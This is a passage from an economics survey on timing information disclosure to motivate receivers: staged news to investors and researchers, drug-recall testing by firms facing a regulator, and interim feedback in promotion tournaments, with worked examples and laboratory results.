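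If the project is worth 3, he would gain about 0.32 from that arrangement. The startup takes this gain by staying silent for roughly the first 1.59 years and reporting completion promptly after that, which raises expected funding to 1.78 years. The startup is leading him on, much as the sender did in the example with a belief of 1/2.

If the project is worth only 2.4, a promise of prompt news of completion isn't enough to get the investor to start, because he would lose about 0.03. The startup then has to add an interim deadline. It promises to tell him at 1.74 years if the first stage still isn't done, in which case he withdraws. The money he saves by withdrawing just offsets the 0.03 loss. Earlier deadlines, down to a point, would also get him to start, but they would reduce the startup's funding.

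Senkov proves that the startup always uses good news first and adds bad news only when good news is not enough. Delaying news of completion only moves money from the investor to the startup, whereas stopping an unfinished project also destroys some chance of success, which leaves less for the startup to take. The result still holds if the two sides share the profit or discount the future.

### Unknown rewards

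Liu changes what the receiver doesn't know. A postdoctoral researcher works on a project for the head of his laboratory, and only the head knows how much a success would help the researcher's career. Both can see when the project is finished, which happens at a random time, at a rate that doesn't depend on how long the researcher has already worked.

This last assumption removes the main mechanism in Ely and Szydlowski's model. Two years of work bring the receiver no closer to completing such a project, so one that wasn't worth starting never becomes worth continuing. Liu attributes the difference between the two models to the receiver seeing completion, but the lack of accumulated progress also matters. In the small example, the receiver could see completion and still finished hard tasks that he would have refused at the start.

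The question is then whether the sender gains anything by spreading her disclosures over time. Write λ for the completion rate, c for the cost of effort per year, q for the reward and r for the receiver's discount rate. If he works until the project is finished, his expected payoff is

v(q) = (λq − c)/(r + λ).

The project's reward is either high (H) or low (L). If the receiver works without ever giving up, his expected payoff is v(H), which is positive, or v(L), which is negative. If he plans to give up at time τ, that payoff is multiplied by 1 − e^(−(r + λ)τ). The receiver wants to avoid low-reward projects, but the sender wants him to work on both kinds.

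Suppose a project takes two years on average (λ = 0.5), effort costs 1 per year and r is 0.1. The high reward is 4 and the low reward is 1, so v(H) is 1.67 and v(L) is −0.83. The agent initially believes the reward is high with probability 1/4, so he won't start. Under the best one-off disclosure, when the reward is low, he is told so with probability 1/3. If he isn't told this, his belief that the reward is high rises to 1/3, which makes him just willing to start, and he works until the project is finished.

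The sender could instead say nothing for a while and then tell him everything. He would work on every low-reward project for the same length of time and then quit. The longest delay he accepts, T, makes his loss on these projects equal to his gain on the high-reward ones:

3/4 × 0.83 × (1 − e^(−0.6T)) = 1/4 × 1.67.

This gives a T of about 1.83 years. Under both policies, the receiver's overall payoff is zero and he always finishes high-reward projects, so the sender's payoff differs only on low-reward projects. The next table shows her payoff from those projects as a share of what she would get if he never abandoned them.

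| Sender's discount rate | One-off disclosure | Full disclosure after 1.83 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 (same as the receiver's) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Delaying disclosure shifts the receiver's work earlier. He starts every low-reward project instead of two thirds of them, but he never works on one for longer than 1.83 years. The sender likes this exchange if she is less patient than he is. Liu proves that when the completion rate is the same for both kinds of project, disclosure over time beats a single disclosure if and only if the sender is less patient than the receiver. In that case, her best policy is to delay for as long as the receiver will accept and then disclose everything.

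Liu acknowledges that this isn't the usual assumption about an employer and an employee. His example is a laboratory head who has just hired someone and is about to face a promotion review.

The second condition doesn't depend on patience and applies if high-reward projects also tend to finish sooner. The longer the researcher works without success, the more likely his project is to be low-reward, and eventually he gives up, sometimes on a high-reward project that has been slow. Suppose high-reward projects finish at a rate of 0.5 per year and low-reward ones at 0.3. If he starts with a belief of 0.6 that the reward is high, two years without success reduce it to about 0.5.

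The sender can stop this decline by promising to tell him if the project is low-reward. If she reveals low-reward projects at random at a rate of 0.2 per year, both kinds leave the pool of unfinished, unrevealed projects at the same rate, 0.5 per year, so his belief stays at 0.6. Her silence is good news that exactly offsets the bad news that he hasn't finished. Liu shows that a patient sender does best with this kind of random disclosure, while an impatient one still prefers the longest possible delay. If high-reward projects take longer instead, a receiver who keeps working becomes more optimistic without the sender's help, and only the first condition remains.

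The conclusions mostly survive two extensions. With more than two possible rewards and a common completion rate, patience still decides whether to delay, and an impatient sender tells the receiver at each moment whether the reward is above or below some cutoff. If she can also pay wages that depend on the date and the project's reward, but not on his effort or on completion, she reveals information in the same way as before. (A bonus for completing the work gives her other reasons to hide progress.)

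### A laboratory test

Du and Shahriar (2024), in *Information disclosure in mitigating moral hazard*, tested the case for delaying disclosure in an experiment with people as both senders and receivers. The receiver decided whether to take on a task of uncertain difficulty. The theory predicted that he would do only easy tasks if told the difficulty immediately, but might carry on with a hard one if told later.

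When immediate disclosure wasn't available to the sender, delayed disclosure motivated more work from receivers than either immediate disclosure or no disclosure did, as predicted. When the sender could choose between immediate and delayed disclosure and chose delay, that advantage disappeared.

Du and Shahriar explain this by intention-based reciprocity. On their account, a receiver who knows that the sender could have told him the truth at once sees her silence as unkind and works less in response. If she could not have told him at once, he does not blame her.

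The small example suggests why even mild resentment could have a large effect. Immediate disclosure gives the receiver 0.5 on average, while the sender's best policy gives him 0 and leaves him indifferent about starting. He therefore loses nothing by refusing to start, while she loses 3 periods of work. But a receiver who learns after two periods that the task is hard can still gain 1 by finishing, so he would lose that by quitting in retaliation. If reciprocity is the explanation and it is fairly weak, most of the lost effort should come from receivers who never start.

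The same behaviour could have another cause. If a sender already knows the difficulty when she chooses between the two policies, a receiver may suspect that she chose delay because the task is hard. His belief that the task is easy would fall, and in the example any fall from 1/3 is enough to stop him. He would stop because of this inference, without wishing to punish anybody. This can't happen if the sender has to choose before anyone knows the difficulty, as the theory assumes, and reciprocity is then the much more natural explanation.

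Either way, a sender who gets as much work as she can from the receiver has no margin for error. To leave some margin in the example, she could tell him the truth about half of the hard tasks instead of a third. Expected work would fall from 3 periods to about 2.4, and he would gain 0.125 by starting. But she can't remove the grievance entirely. Every hard task he finishes leaves him worse off than if she had told him the truth at the start, so any policy that gets him to finish hard tasks gives him less than the 0.5 he would get from immediate disclosure.

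## Persuading a decision-maker to wait, with and without commitment

A worker who keeps going because he expects news later relies on the sender to provide it when she said she would. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, work out when such a promise is credible without long-run commitment. Their receiver decides when to take an irreversible step, and their sender wants him to take it later. (They call the receiver the "principal" and the sender the "agent".) Their model is the full version of the game between a regulator and a medical device maker in Horner and Skrzypacz's survey.

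Their main application is the recall of drugs and devices by the US Food and Drug Administration. The company wants the regulator to wait for stronger evidence of harm than he thinks necessary. It can't pay him to wait, but it can choose which safety trials to run and when.

### Payoffs, public news and tests

If the receiver acts at time t, he gets θXₜ − I_R and the sender gets θXₜ − I_S, both discounted at rate r. In a drug recall, θ is 1 if the drug is harmful and 0 if it is safe, and Xₜ measures how much damage a harmful drug does. I_R and I_S measure the benefit of keeping the drug on the market, relative to the weight each side puts on the damage. The company's I_S is larger than the regulator's I_R, so the company wants a later recall.

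Both sides see X, which changes by random percentages as public news arrives, for instance about interactions with other medicines. The quality θ never changes, and neither side knows it at the start. Only the sender can test for it. She chooses how informative each test is, but she can't hide the result. Orlov and colleagues argue informally that the same outcomes are possible if she knows θ from the start, as long as the receiver infers nothing from her choice of test.

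Suppose first that she runs no tests, and the receiver believes the drug is harmful with probability y. He doesn't act as soon as the expected gain is positive, because X may fall and he can't undo a recall. Instead he waits until X reaches

x₀ = [k/(k − 1)] × I_R/y,

where k is the root above 1 of φ²k(k − 1)/2 + μk = r, and μ and φ are the trend and volatility of X. With no trend, a volatility of 20 percent a year and a discount rate of 4 percent, k is 2. He then acts when the expected damage yX is twice the cost. Another convenient fact is that a payoff of 1, received when X first climbs from x to z, is worth (x/z)² today.

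Suppose I_R is 1, I_S is 3, the current X is 2 and the receiver's belief y is 0.75. Without tests, the receiver recalls the drug when X reaches 2.67. If he knew it was harmful, he would recall it at 2, while the company would want him to wait until X reached 6. Neither would recall a drug they knew to be safe, so both gain if tests clear the safe drugs, and they disagree only about when to recall the harmful ones.

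### Promising to reveal everything later

With long-run commitment, the sender can promise to stay silent until X reaches some level z and then reveal θ completely. The receiver compares waiting for this with acting alone at x₀, where his expected gain is I_R/(k − 1). He is indifferent when

y(x/z)ᵏ(z − I_R) = (x/x₀)ᵏ × I_R/(k − 1).

The left side is his payoff if, at level z, he recalls only harmful drugs. In the example, the current level x cancels and the condition becomes 4(z − 1)/z² = y. With y = 0.75, the latest disclosure he will wait for is at z = 4.

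She does best to disclose everything at this one point. With w = 1/z, the receiver's payoff for each harmful drug recalled at z is proportional to w − w², and the sender's to w − 3w². Both are concave in w, so if she spread the recalls over several levels of X, both sides would gain from replacing those levels with a single one in between. Orlov and colleagues prove the general result that a sender with long-run commitment says nothing until X reaches a fixed level and then reveals everything. The more worried the receiver is at the start, the lower that level has to be, unless he is already willing to wait for the sender's own preferred level.

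| What the sender does | When the receiver recalls a harmful drug | When he recalls a safe drug | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals everything at the start | X = 2 | Never | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| Runs no tests | X = 2.67 | X = 2.67 | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| Promises to reveal everything at X = 4 | X = 4 | Never | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Reveals everything at X = 6 (her ideal) | X = 6 | Never | 0.25 | 0.42 |

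With the promise, she gets three quarters of her ideal payoff, and the receiver is exactly as well off as with no tests. He makes better decisions about safe drugs but loses as much by recalling harmful ones later than he would like.

### When the date arrives

Now suppose the sender can commit to the design of today's test but not to tomorrow's. When X reaches 4, full disclosure would be worth 0.75 to her at that moment, since three drugs in four are harmful and she gains 4 − 3 = 1 from recalling each of those. A weaker test raises her payoff to 0.85 by delaying some of the recalls. It reports "harmful" with probability 7/16 and otherwise lowers the receiver's belief to 5/9, at which he would rather wait for full disclosure at X = 6 than act immediately.

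The change hurts the receiver. At X = 4, full disclosure would have given him 2.25, but the weaker test gives him 2.01, barely more than the 2 he would get by recalling the drug immediately. If he foresees this, waiting for X = 4 is worth 0.50 to him at the start, less than the 0.56 he gets by acting alone. So he doesn't wait, and the promise doesn't help her.

By contrast, she wants to keep her promise to reveal everything at X = 6. Once damage is that high, she too wants to recall a harmful drug immediately, and she is also happy for a test to clear a safe one. The receiver can therefore rely on disclosure at this level, but he will wait for it only if his belief is at most 4(6 − 1)/6² = 5/9.

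If the sender's bias is smaller, the receiver can rely on an earlier disclosure. A sender with I_S = 2 wants to recall harmful drugs at X = 4, the latest disclosure that a receiver with a belief of 0.75 will accept. She therefore gets her ideal outcome for any bias up to this size, so long-run commitment doesn't benefit her. With I_S = 1.5 she discloses at X = 3, and the receiver's payoff rises to 0.67. He gains from her information only when her bias is small enough that, at some stage, she discloses earlier than the latest point he would accept.

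Orlov and colleagues show that the range of beliefs at which he will wait for her preferred date also grows when knowing θ is more valuable. If a low θ is worth nothing, as in the recall example, the range also grows when public news is more volatile, because X then reaches the disclosure level sooner.

### Small releases of bad news

A sender with I_S = 3 can't use a promise to keep a receiver who starts at 0.75 from acting. Instead, she waits until he is about to act, then releases just enough information to stop him, which Orlov and colleagues call "pipetting". Each time X reaches a new high above 2.67, she runs a test that will probably find nothing. If the test shows harm, he recalls the drug; otherwise, his belief falls to the point where he is indifferent between acting and waiting.

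The table follows 100 drugs that start at X = 2, of which 75 are harmful, as X rises.

| Highest X so far | Belief in harm if no test has found any | Harmful drugs recalled | Harmful drugs still on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.67 | 0.75 | 0 | 75 |
| 2.8 | 0.71 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 3.0 | 0.67 | 25 | 50 |
| 3.6 | 0.56 | 43.75 | 31.25 |
| 6.0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

At X = 3.6 the receiver's belief reaches 5/9, at which he is willing to wait for full disclosure at X = 6. The tests then stop, and nothing more happens until X reaches 6 unless the news about X permanently improves. The sender's total payoff is about 0.10, roughly half what the promise at X = 4 would have earned her with commitment.

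These tests have no value to the receiver, just as the prosecutor's investigation has none to the judge, so his payoff stays at 0.56. He correctly expects no benefit from later tests and plans as if there were none, so the sender can't use them to make him wait beyond his own threshold. Her policy looks like the greedy policy for a myopic investor, although this receiver is forward-looking.

In the table, if a test shows harm while X is below 6, the regulator imposes a recall that the company would have liked to postpone. At X = 6 the company recalls the drug voluntarily. Orlov and colleagues therefore suggest that a long series of inconclusive tests may be a warning sign. They also predict that companies will outsource trials to contract research organisations, which can be bound to a schedule, and that these trials will be later but more informative than the companies' own. Their support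 for the recall pattern is anecdotal. Outsourced trials are common, but companies have other reasons to use them, such as cost, so the practice alone is weak evidence for the prediction.

### A sender who wants action sooner

The results change if the sender has the lower cost and wants the receiver to act early. For example, a product manager wants to launch a product and bears none of the cost (I_S = 0), while the executive who decides has I_R = 1. X is the market size and θ is what customers will pay, either 1 or 0.5. With the same volatility and discount rate, the executive would launch at X = 2 if he knew θ was high and at X = 4 if he knew it was low.

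Suppose X is 2.5 and he thinks θ is high with probability 0.7. If no further information could arrive, he would launch at once, and the manager would get 0.85 × 2.5, or about 2.13. But if X fell to 2, he would no longer launch on his current belief, and she would want to reveal θ in the hope of an immediate launch. He knows this, so at X = 2.5 he would rather wait and see whether X falls. His waiting then gives her a reason to reveal θ sooner, which makes waiting even more attractive to him.

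She ends up disclosing everything at the start, because a partial disclosure wouldn't change his decision. He refuses to launch until he knows θ or X reaches 4, and this refusal is credible because he expects to learn θ in the next instant and so loses almost nothing by waiting. With probability 0.3 the news is bad and the launch has to wait until X reaches 4. Her payoff is about 1.98, less than the 2.13 she would get if she had no access to information.

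Orlov and colleagues prove that such a sender is worse off in every equilibrium of the kind they study, for a range of beliefs just above the receiver's own threshold (0.6 to about 0.8 in the example). She could avoid this loss if she could promise silence. When a low θ makes the product worthless and the sender gains from any launch, her best policy with commitment is a single early message like the prosecutor's, followed by permanent silence. Without commitment, a receiver who has just heard that message waits because he expects more to come.

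All of this assumes the sender can produce evidence the receiver can check. Orlov and colleagues compare their results with an earlier model by Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko in which the sender can only make claims. A sender with a small bias towards delay does as well with claims as with evidence. With claims alone, a sender with a large bias towards delay can't persuade the receiver to wait at all, and one who wants early action can't convince him of the truth even when it favours her.

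### Interim news that makes a promise keep itself

Koh and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion for a sender who wants delay. In their model, the state is fixed and the receiver decides when to make a single, irreversible choice. Payoffs can depend on the state, the action and the date in almost any way. They show that if the sender never loses from delay, she can do as well without long-run commitment as with it, but she may have to tell the receiver more along the way.

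With commitment, she again only needs to tell him "continue" until it is time to stop. His reservation value is now what he would get by stopping immediately. Once part of the wait is over, he often strictly prefers to continue, so she is tempted to make him wait longer than she committed to, like the sender who hides the length of a task.

A receiver has to choose between two equally likely answers. He gets 1 for choosing the right one and loses 0.1 for each minute he waits. The sender knows the answer and earns money from every minute he stays. The full answer is worth 0.5 to him, so he will wait at most 5 minutes for it on average. Each extra minute is worth less to the sender than the one before, so she prefers a certain 5 minutes to a gamble with the same average. For example, if she earns the square root of the minutes, a certain 5 minutes gives her 2.24, while disclosing the answer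 at a random time, with a constant rate and a 5-minute average, gives her 1.98.

Her best policy with commitment is therefore to say nothing for 5 minutes and then give him the answer. Without commitment, she will want to change when she gives it. The table compares this policy with one that gives him hints along the way, leaving out the cost of the minutes he has already waited.

| Minutes waited | Payoff from waiting for the answer at minute 5 | Payoff from guessing now, after silence | Latest date he would accept, after silence | Payoff from guessing now, with hints | Latest date he would accept, with hints |
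|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.9 | 5 |

After 3 minutes of silence, the sender could postpone the date to minute 8 and the decision-maker would still stay, because guessing immediately would give him only 0.5. If he expected her to do this, he would never have started waiting. Hints prevent the postponement by raising his payoff from guessing immediately as fast as his payoff from waiting. With hints, he can guess correctly with probability 0.8 after 3 minutes, so he would leave if she asked him to stay even a moment beyond minute 5.

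The hints have to be inconclusive, or he would leave immediately. After 1 minute, he has a belief of 0.6 in one of the answers. During the next minute, the hints strengthen this belief to 0.7 with probability 3/4 and reverse it with probability 1/4, leaving him at 0.7 in favour of the other answer. Koh and colleagues call such reversals "plot twists". They become rarer as he learns more, with a probability of 1/6 in the third minute and 1/10 in the fifth. He waits 5 minutes and learns the answer at the end, as he would under the silent policy, and both players' payoffs are the same as with commitment.

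If the sender's original promise is her best one and the receiver is exactly indifferent between stopping and continuing, she can't later find a plan for the remaining time that she likes better and he would accept. He would accept a new plan only if it gave him at least his current reservation value, which is what the old plan gives him. If she preferred such a plan, she could have included it in her original promise without weakening his earlier reasons to wait, so that promise wouldn't have been her best one. The argument fails if he has something to gain from continuing, because the new plan could take that gain away and so undermine his earlier reasons to wait.

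Because the receiver is indifferent between waiting and guessing immediately, he can also credibly threaten to guess and leave as soon as an expected hint fails to arrive. This threat deters the sender from saving hints for later, whereas Ball's short punishments deter the receiver from disobeying.

### When advice to continue is enough

Some optimal policies leave the receiver indifferent without any hints. Suppose the sender in the example gains more from each extra minute than from the one before, so she likes risk about how long he stays. She can reveal the answer at a random time, with a constant arrival rate of 0.2 per minute. However long he has waited, he still knows nothing about the answer and expects to wait another 5 minutes, so he never has any surplus for her to take. Koh and colleagues prove a general form of this result in a June 2026 version of their paper. If both players'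 payoffs are suitably convex in time, simple advice to continue is credible by itself. If both are concave and the sender's plan starts with a period in which nobody stops, an impatient receiver has surplus during that period, and the sender has to use it up with informative messages.

Hébert and Zhong (2026), in *Engagement Maximization*, find a similar policy for a platform that wants to keep a user who can absorb only limited information at a time. The platform sends rare but highly informative signals, and until one arrives the user remains as uncertain as at the start. The platform earns as much as it would with full commitment. Koh and Sanguanmoo, in *Attention Capture*, study a designer who cares only about how long someone pays attention, and show that random interim beliefs like those in the example always make long-run commitment unnecessary.

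In many cases, the sender also cares about what the receiver does when he stops. In the prosecutor example, suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.3 and each month of trial lowers the judge's payoff by 0.1. The prosecutor now gets 1 plus 0.12 per month of trial if the judge convicts, and 0.07 per month if he acquits. Under Koh and colleagues' conditions, her best policy starts with the same disclosure as before, which clears 40 defendants in 100 and leaves the judge with a belief of 0.5. For the next four months, she looks only for conclusive proof of innocence, such as an alibi, which turns up at a rate of 10 percent a month.

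This is just often enough to make waiting worthwhile for the judge. By the end, her search has cleared about 20 more defendants, his belief that the rest are guilty has risen to about 0.75, and he convicts them. She gets about 0.62, compared with 0.60 from the one-off investigation. The number of innocent people convicted falls from 30 to about 10, because she gives the judge more accurate information in return for waiting. The judge is indifferent throughout, so she needs no further commitment. If she gained more from delay in trials that end in acquittal, she might instead search for conclusive proof of guilt, so that convictions came early and acquittals late.

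### Why the public news matters

The drug company would have difficulty saving its promise to disclose at X = 4 in the same way, by giving the regulator some information early, because X can fall again. While X is below 2.67, the regulator is exactly indifferent between relying on the promise and acting alone. Above that level he gains a little from waiting. At X = 3, for example, waiting for the disclosure is worth about 1.27 to him, and a recall is worth 1.25.

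At X = 3, she could use up this gain by clearing the drug only if it is safe, with an overall probability of 1/64. If she didn't clear it, his belief in harm would rise from 0.75 to about 0.76, and he would be just willing to wait. But if X then fell back to 2.5, he would no longer accept the promise, because he was exactly indifferent there at a belief of 0.75 and would now be more worried, and she couldn't take the information back. This never happens in the guessing example, because each passing minute brings the answer closer and his gain from waiting can only grow.

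Koh and colleagues discuss the same obstacle in an August 2024 version of their paper. They conclude that the sender needs full commitment in a game resembling the one in Orlov and colleagues' paper. To keep her promise credible, she has to release information early enough to raise the receiver's reservation value, but she may not have it yet. She can test the drug whenever she wants, but she can't tell the receiver which way the public news will move. They reach the same conclusion about Ely's email alerts when the worker is forward-looking, since a sender can't report an email that hasn't arrived.

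The papers also differ in what strategies may depend on. Orlov and colleagues look for equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the current X and the current belief, so the receiver can't act differently just because the sender broke a promise. Koh and colleagues let behaviour depend on the whole history. Even then, the promise to disclose at X = 4 wouldn't be credible without commitment. To enforce it, the receiver would have to threaten an immediate recall if the sender ran the weaker test instead. But after a clean result from that test, he would get 1.23 by waiting for the disclosure at X = 6 and only 1.22 from a recall, so the sender knows he would wait.

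## Performance feedback halfway through a contest

Ederer (2010), in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, asks whether an employer should tell two workers competing for one promotion how they stand halfway through. The workers can change what a mid-year review will show, because it reports on their own work, whereas a regulator waiting for a drug trial can't change its results.

The employer is the sender and the two workers are the receivers. She can judge their performance better than they can, since much of it is a matter of teamwork or originality. The prize is fixed, and she wants to maximize their total output. Before the contest, she commits either to tell both workers the gap between them after the first period or to tell them nothing. Whether they get the report doesn't depend on how hard they have worked, so it doesn't reward obedience, and it can affect first-period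 effort only because they anticipate it. Football leagues face a similar choice, and they usually schedule the last round of matches at the same time so that teams know less about the other results that affect them.

### Effort after the report

In the simplest version, a worker's output in each period is his effort plus luck, and the worker with the higher total over both periods wins a prize worth 1. Effort e costs him c(e). Let G be worker A's lead after the first period, which is negative if he is behind. The difference between the two workers' luck in the second period is distributed symmetrically around zero, with cumulative distribution F.

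If the workers know G, A wins with probability F(G + e_A − e_B). A little more effort raises this probability at the rate f(G + e_A − e_B), where f is the density of F, and he stops where that rate equals his marginal cost, c′(e_A). B's extra effort raises his own chance of winning at exactly the same rate. Extra effort matters only if the result would otherwise be a near-tie, and a near-tie is equally likely from either worker's point of view. The leader and the laggard therefore work equally hard, their efforts cancel, and

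c′(e₂) = f(G).

If luck has a bell-shaped distribution, f is highest when G is zero, so both workers try hardest in a close race. A large gap discourages the leader as much as the laggard. Workers who don't know G respond to the average of f over all possible gaps, so c′(e₂) = E[f(G)].

Suppose a close race and an uneven one are equally likely. Effort raises a worker's chance of winning at a rate of 0.8 in the close race and 0.2 in the uneven one, so workers who get no feedback base their effort on the average, 0.5.

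| Marginal cost of effort | Effort in a close race | Effort in an uneven race | Average effort with feedback | Effort without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| e² | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| √e | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Marginal cost averages 0.5 under both policies, because the workers always set it equal to the marginal chance of winning. Feedback only makes their effort vary. If marginal cost is convex, as e² is, Jensen's inequality implies that varying effort has a higher average marginal cost than steady effort with the same mean, so mean effort must be lower with feedback to keep the average marginal cost at 0.5. If marginal cost is concave, as √e is, the inequality reverses and feedback raises mean effort. If it is linear, feedback doesn't change mean effort.

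In all three cases the workers would prefer to get no feedback. Each wins half the time under either policy, but feedback makes their effort vary, which raises its average cost. When marginal cost is e, for example, the average cost of second-period effort is 0.17 with feedback and 0.125 without it.

### Why the workers don't compete for a good report

Ederer shows that in this version of the model, knowing that a report is coming doesn't make workers try harder beforehand, although one might expect them to do so to build a lead that would discourage their rivals.

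Suppose A works a little harder in the first period and moves the gap by 1 in his favour. If he would have been ahead by 10, he is ahead by 11, and B eases off because the race is less close. If he would have been behind by 10, he is behind by 9, and B works harder because the race is closer. The two cases are equally likely, and B's response changes A's chance of winning by the same amount in each, so the effects cancel. A's own second-period effort also changes, but he was already choosing it optimally, so a small change gains him nothing. Feedback therefore guides second-period effort without adding any reward for first-period effort.

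Aoyagi (2010), in *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, reaches the same conclusion by another argument. Any report based on the gap alone adds as much to one worker's incentive to work in the first period as it takes away from the other's, so if both choose the same effort, the report cannot change either worker's incentive. This can fail if the sender also reports the workers' combined output, because that news can raise or lower both incentives together.

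The cancellation also requires a rival. Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico (2002), in *The Incentive Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations*, study a single worker and find that feedback often makes him work harder if his pay scheme is fixed. They also find that if the sender chooses the scheme too, she can get the same effort more cheaply without feedback. According to Aoyagi, the extra effort in their model comes mainly from the first stage.

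The curvature result and the cancellation can both hold even when workers have lasting differences in ability. They hold in Ederer's model, where output is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and nobody knows the abilities at the start. A worker who is behind has two reasons to be pessimistic, because he has to close the gap and his opponent is probably more able. Effort therefore responds more strongly to the gap. But ability doesn't change how much extra effort adds to output, so workers still care about ability only because it affects how close the contest is.

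### When ability makes effort more productive

The results change if output is ability multiplied by effort, plus luck. A worker who thinks he has high ability expects each hour of work to produce more, so a report that changes his estimate of his ability also changes how hard he works.

To isolate this, Ederer first assumes that second-period luck is uniformly distributed over a wide range, so that f is a constant and the size of the gap has no direct effect on effort. In the second period each worker then sets

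c′(e₂) = f × (his expected ability, given the gap).

The report encourages the leader and discourages the laggard. Suppose both workers initially expect to have an ability of 1, f is 0.05 and marginal cost is 0.1e, so a worker's best effort is half his expected ability. Without feedback, each chooses an effort of 0.5, and total expected output is 1. If the report raises the leader's expected ability to 1.5 and lowers the laggard's to 0.5, they choose 0.75 and 0.25. Total effort is unchanged, but total expected output rises to 1.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.25, because the report moves effort from the worker who is probably less able to the one who is probably more able. Ederer calls this the sorting effect.

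The workers also try harder before the report. If A does more in the first period, the gap moves in his favour, and B concludes that he himself is less able than he thought. B then works less in the second period, which helps A to win. Without feedback, first-period effort satisfies c′(e₁) = fμ, where μ is expected ability. With feedback it satisfies

c′(e₁) = f(μ + d),

where d is the second-period output that B is expected to lose for each extra unit of A's first-period effort.

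With additive ability the corresponding term is zero, because a better result for A discourages B when A is ahead but encourages him when A is behind, and the two effects cancel. Here a better result for A makes B doubt his own ability whoever is ahead, so nothing offsets the discouragement. Neither worker fools the other in equilibrium, because each knows how hard the other has reason to work and allows for it. But a worker who held back would look less able than he is and encourage his rival, so both keep up the extra effort.

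With uniform luck and quadratic effort costs, feedback therefore raises output in both periods. Ederer warns that this doesn't mean employers should always give it, because the uniform distribution removes the discouraging effect of a large gap. Suppose half of all reports reveal a close race, in which f is 0.08 and both workers still expect an ability of 1. The other half reveal an uneven race, in which f is 0.02 and the expected abilities are 1.5 and 0.5. Efforts are 0.8 each in the close race and 0.3 and 0.1 in the uneven one, so expected output averages 1.05, compared with 1 without feedback. If f were 0.05 in every race, the same reports would raise output to 1.125. Sorting raises output less when f varies because the report separates the workers by ability only in the races where both make little effort.

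Feedback can even reduce output when luck and ability are both normally distributed. The leader then has another reason to relax, because he expects his greater ability to keep him ahead even if he works less. In Ederer's numerical example, ability has a mean and variance of 1. After a gap of 40, about one standard deviation, the leader's effort is about 12 and the laggard's about 5. By the same equations, each would choose about 21 if he did not know the gap. Feedback lowers expected second-period effort in this example, but it still raises total output through harder work in the first period and better sorting in the second.

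When the variance of ability is only 0.5, feedback lowers both total effort and total output, and when the variance is zero, feedback makes no difference. As uncertainty about ability grows, feedback therefore becomes first less attractive and then more so. Ederer notes that it can become less attractive again at a still larger variance, because the workers' efforts become too unequal.

Ideally, the employer would tell workers what they are good at without telling them who is likely to win. Ederer cites evidence that some firms try to do this by holding separate appraisals for development and evaluation at different times of year. But the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a worker who learns that he is very able can guess that he is ahead.

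### Revealing part of the result

Ederer compares only full disclosure and silence, but the sender could also reveal just the leader's name, or whether the gap is above some limit. Aoyagi considers all such policies in the version without ability differences. Any policy sorts the possible gaps into groups, and the workers respond to how much extra effort would raise their chance of winning, averaged over the gaps in the group they hear about. Splitting a group makes their effort vary more. If marginal cost is convex, every split lowers expected effort or leaves it unchanged, so silence is best. Full disclosure is best if marginal cost is concave, because every split then raises expected effort or leaves it unchanged.

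Announcing only who is ahead does not change effort in this model. A lead for A is as likely to be large as a lead for B, so the workers learn nothing about how close the race is from knowing who leads.

Partial disclosure can help if the curvature of marginal cost changes with effort. Aoyagi shows that if marginal cost is convex at low effort and concave at high effort, the sender can do better than with full disclosure by revealing the exact gap only when it is small. Small gaps lead to high effort, where variation raises the average, and large gaps lead to low effort, where variation reduces it. An employer would struggle to use any of these results, though, because they depend on the third derivative of the workers' cost function. The best policy for one sign of that derivative is the worst for the other, and Aoyagi acknowledges that economists do not generally agree on the sign.

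The sender may also be able to choose when to report. *When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* finds that the timing of a report affects how much total effort changes, but not whether it rises or falls. The effect is greatest some time after the halfway point. A plausible reason is that an early report reveals little, because large gaps between contestants haven't had time to develop, while a very late one leaves little effort to change.

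In *Interim Performance Feedback in Multistage Tournaments*, Goltsman and Mukherjee (2011) find that partial disclosure is best for a different reason. Workers in their model either succeed or fail at each stage, and the sender's best policy is to disclose the results only if everyone has done badly.

A small example shows how this can happen. A worker who exerts effort e succeeds with probability e, and the marginal cost of effort is e. The worker with more successes over two stages wins, and a coin toss settles ties. If the workers know they are level after the first stage, each chooses an effort of 0.5 in the second. If they know one is ahead, the leader chooses 0.2 and the laggard 0.4. The table gives the average effort per worker under three policies.

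| What the sender reveals | First-stage effort | Expected second-stage effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.764 |
| Both workers' results | 0.387 | 0.405 | 0.792 |
| Only whether both failed | 0.433 | 0.377 | 0.811 |

Full disclosure produces the most effort in the second stage. But it also tells two workers who both succeed in the first stage that they are level, and each must then exert an effort of 0.5 just to keep an even chance of winning. If the sender reveals only whether both failed, two successful workers don't learn that they are level, and each chooses an effort of about 0.32. This makes success in the first stage more valuable, so both workers try harder to achieve it. Two workers who both fail learn that they are level and have to compete hard, which gives workers another reason to avoid failing.

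The guiding and rewarding effects conflict in this example, as they do in Ball's model, because different policies produce the most effort before and after the report. The example also shows how much the curvature result depends on its assumptions. Marginal cost is linear here, yet full disclosure and silence lead to different amounts of effort, because effort changes the probability of success instead of adding a fixed amount to output.

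### Contests in the laboratory

*Deception and Incentives* (Ederer and Fehr, first circulated in 2007 and revised in 2017) tested the additive model without ability differences. In the experiment, 96 students in Zurich played 15 rounds without feedback and 15 with truthful feedback, facing a new, randomly chosen opponent each round. In each of a round's two stages, students chose an effort between 1 and 100 and paid for it from their earnings, and a computer added random noise. The student with the higher total received 300 units of experimental money and the other 100.

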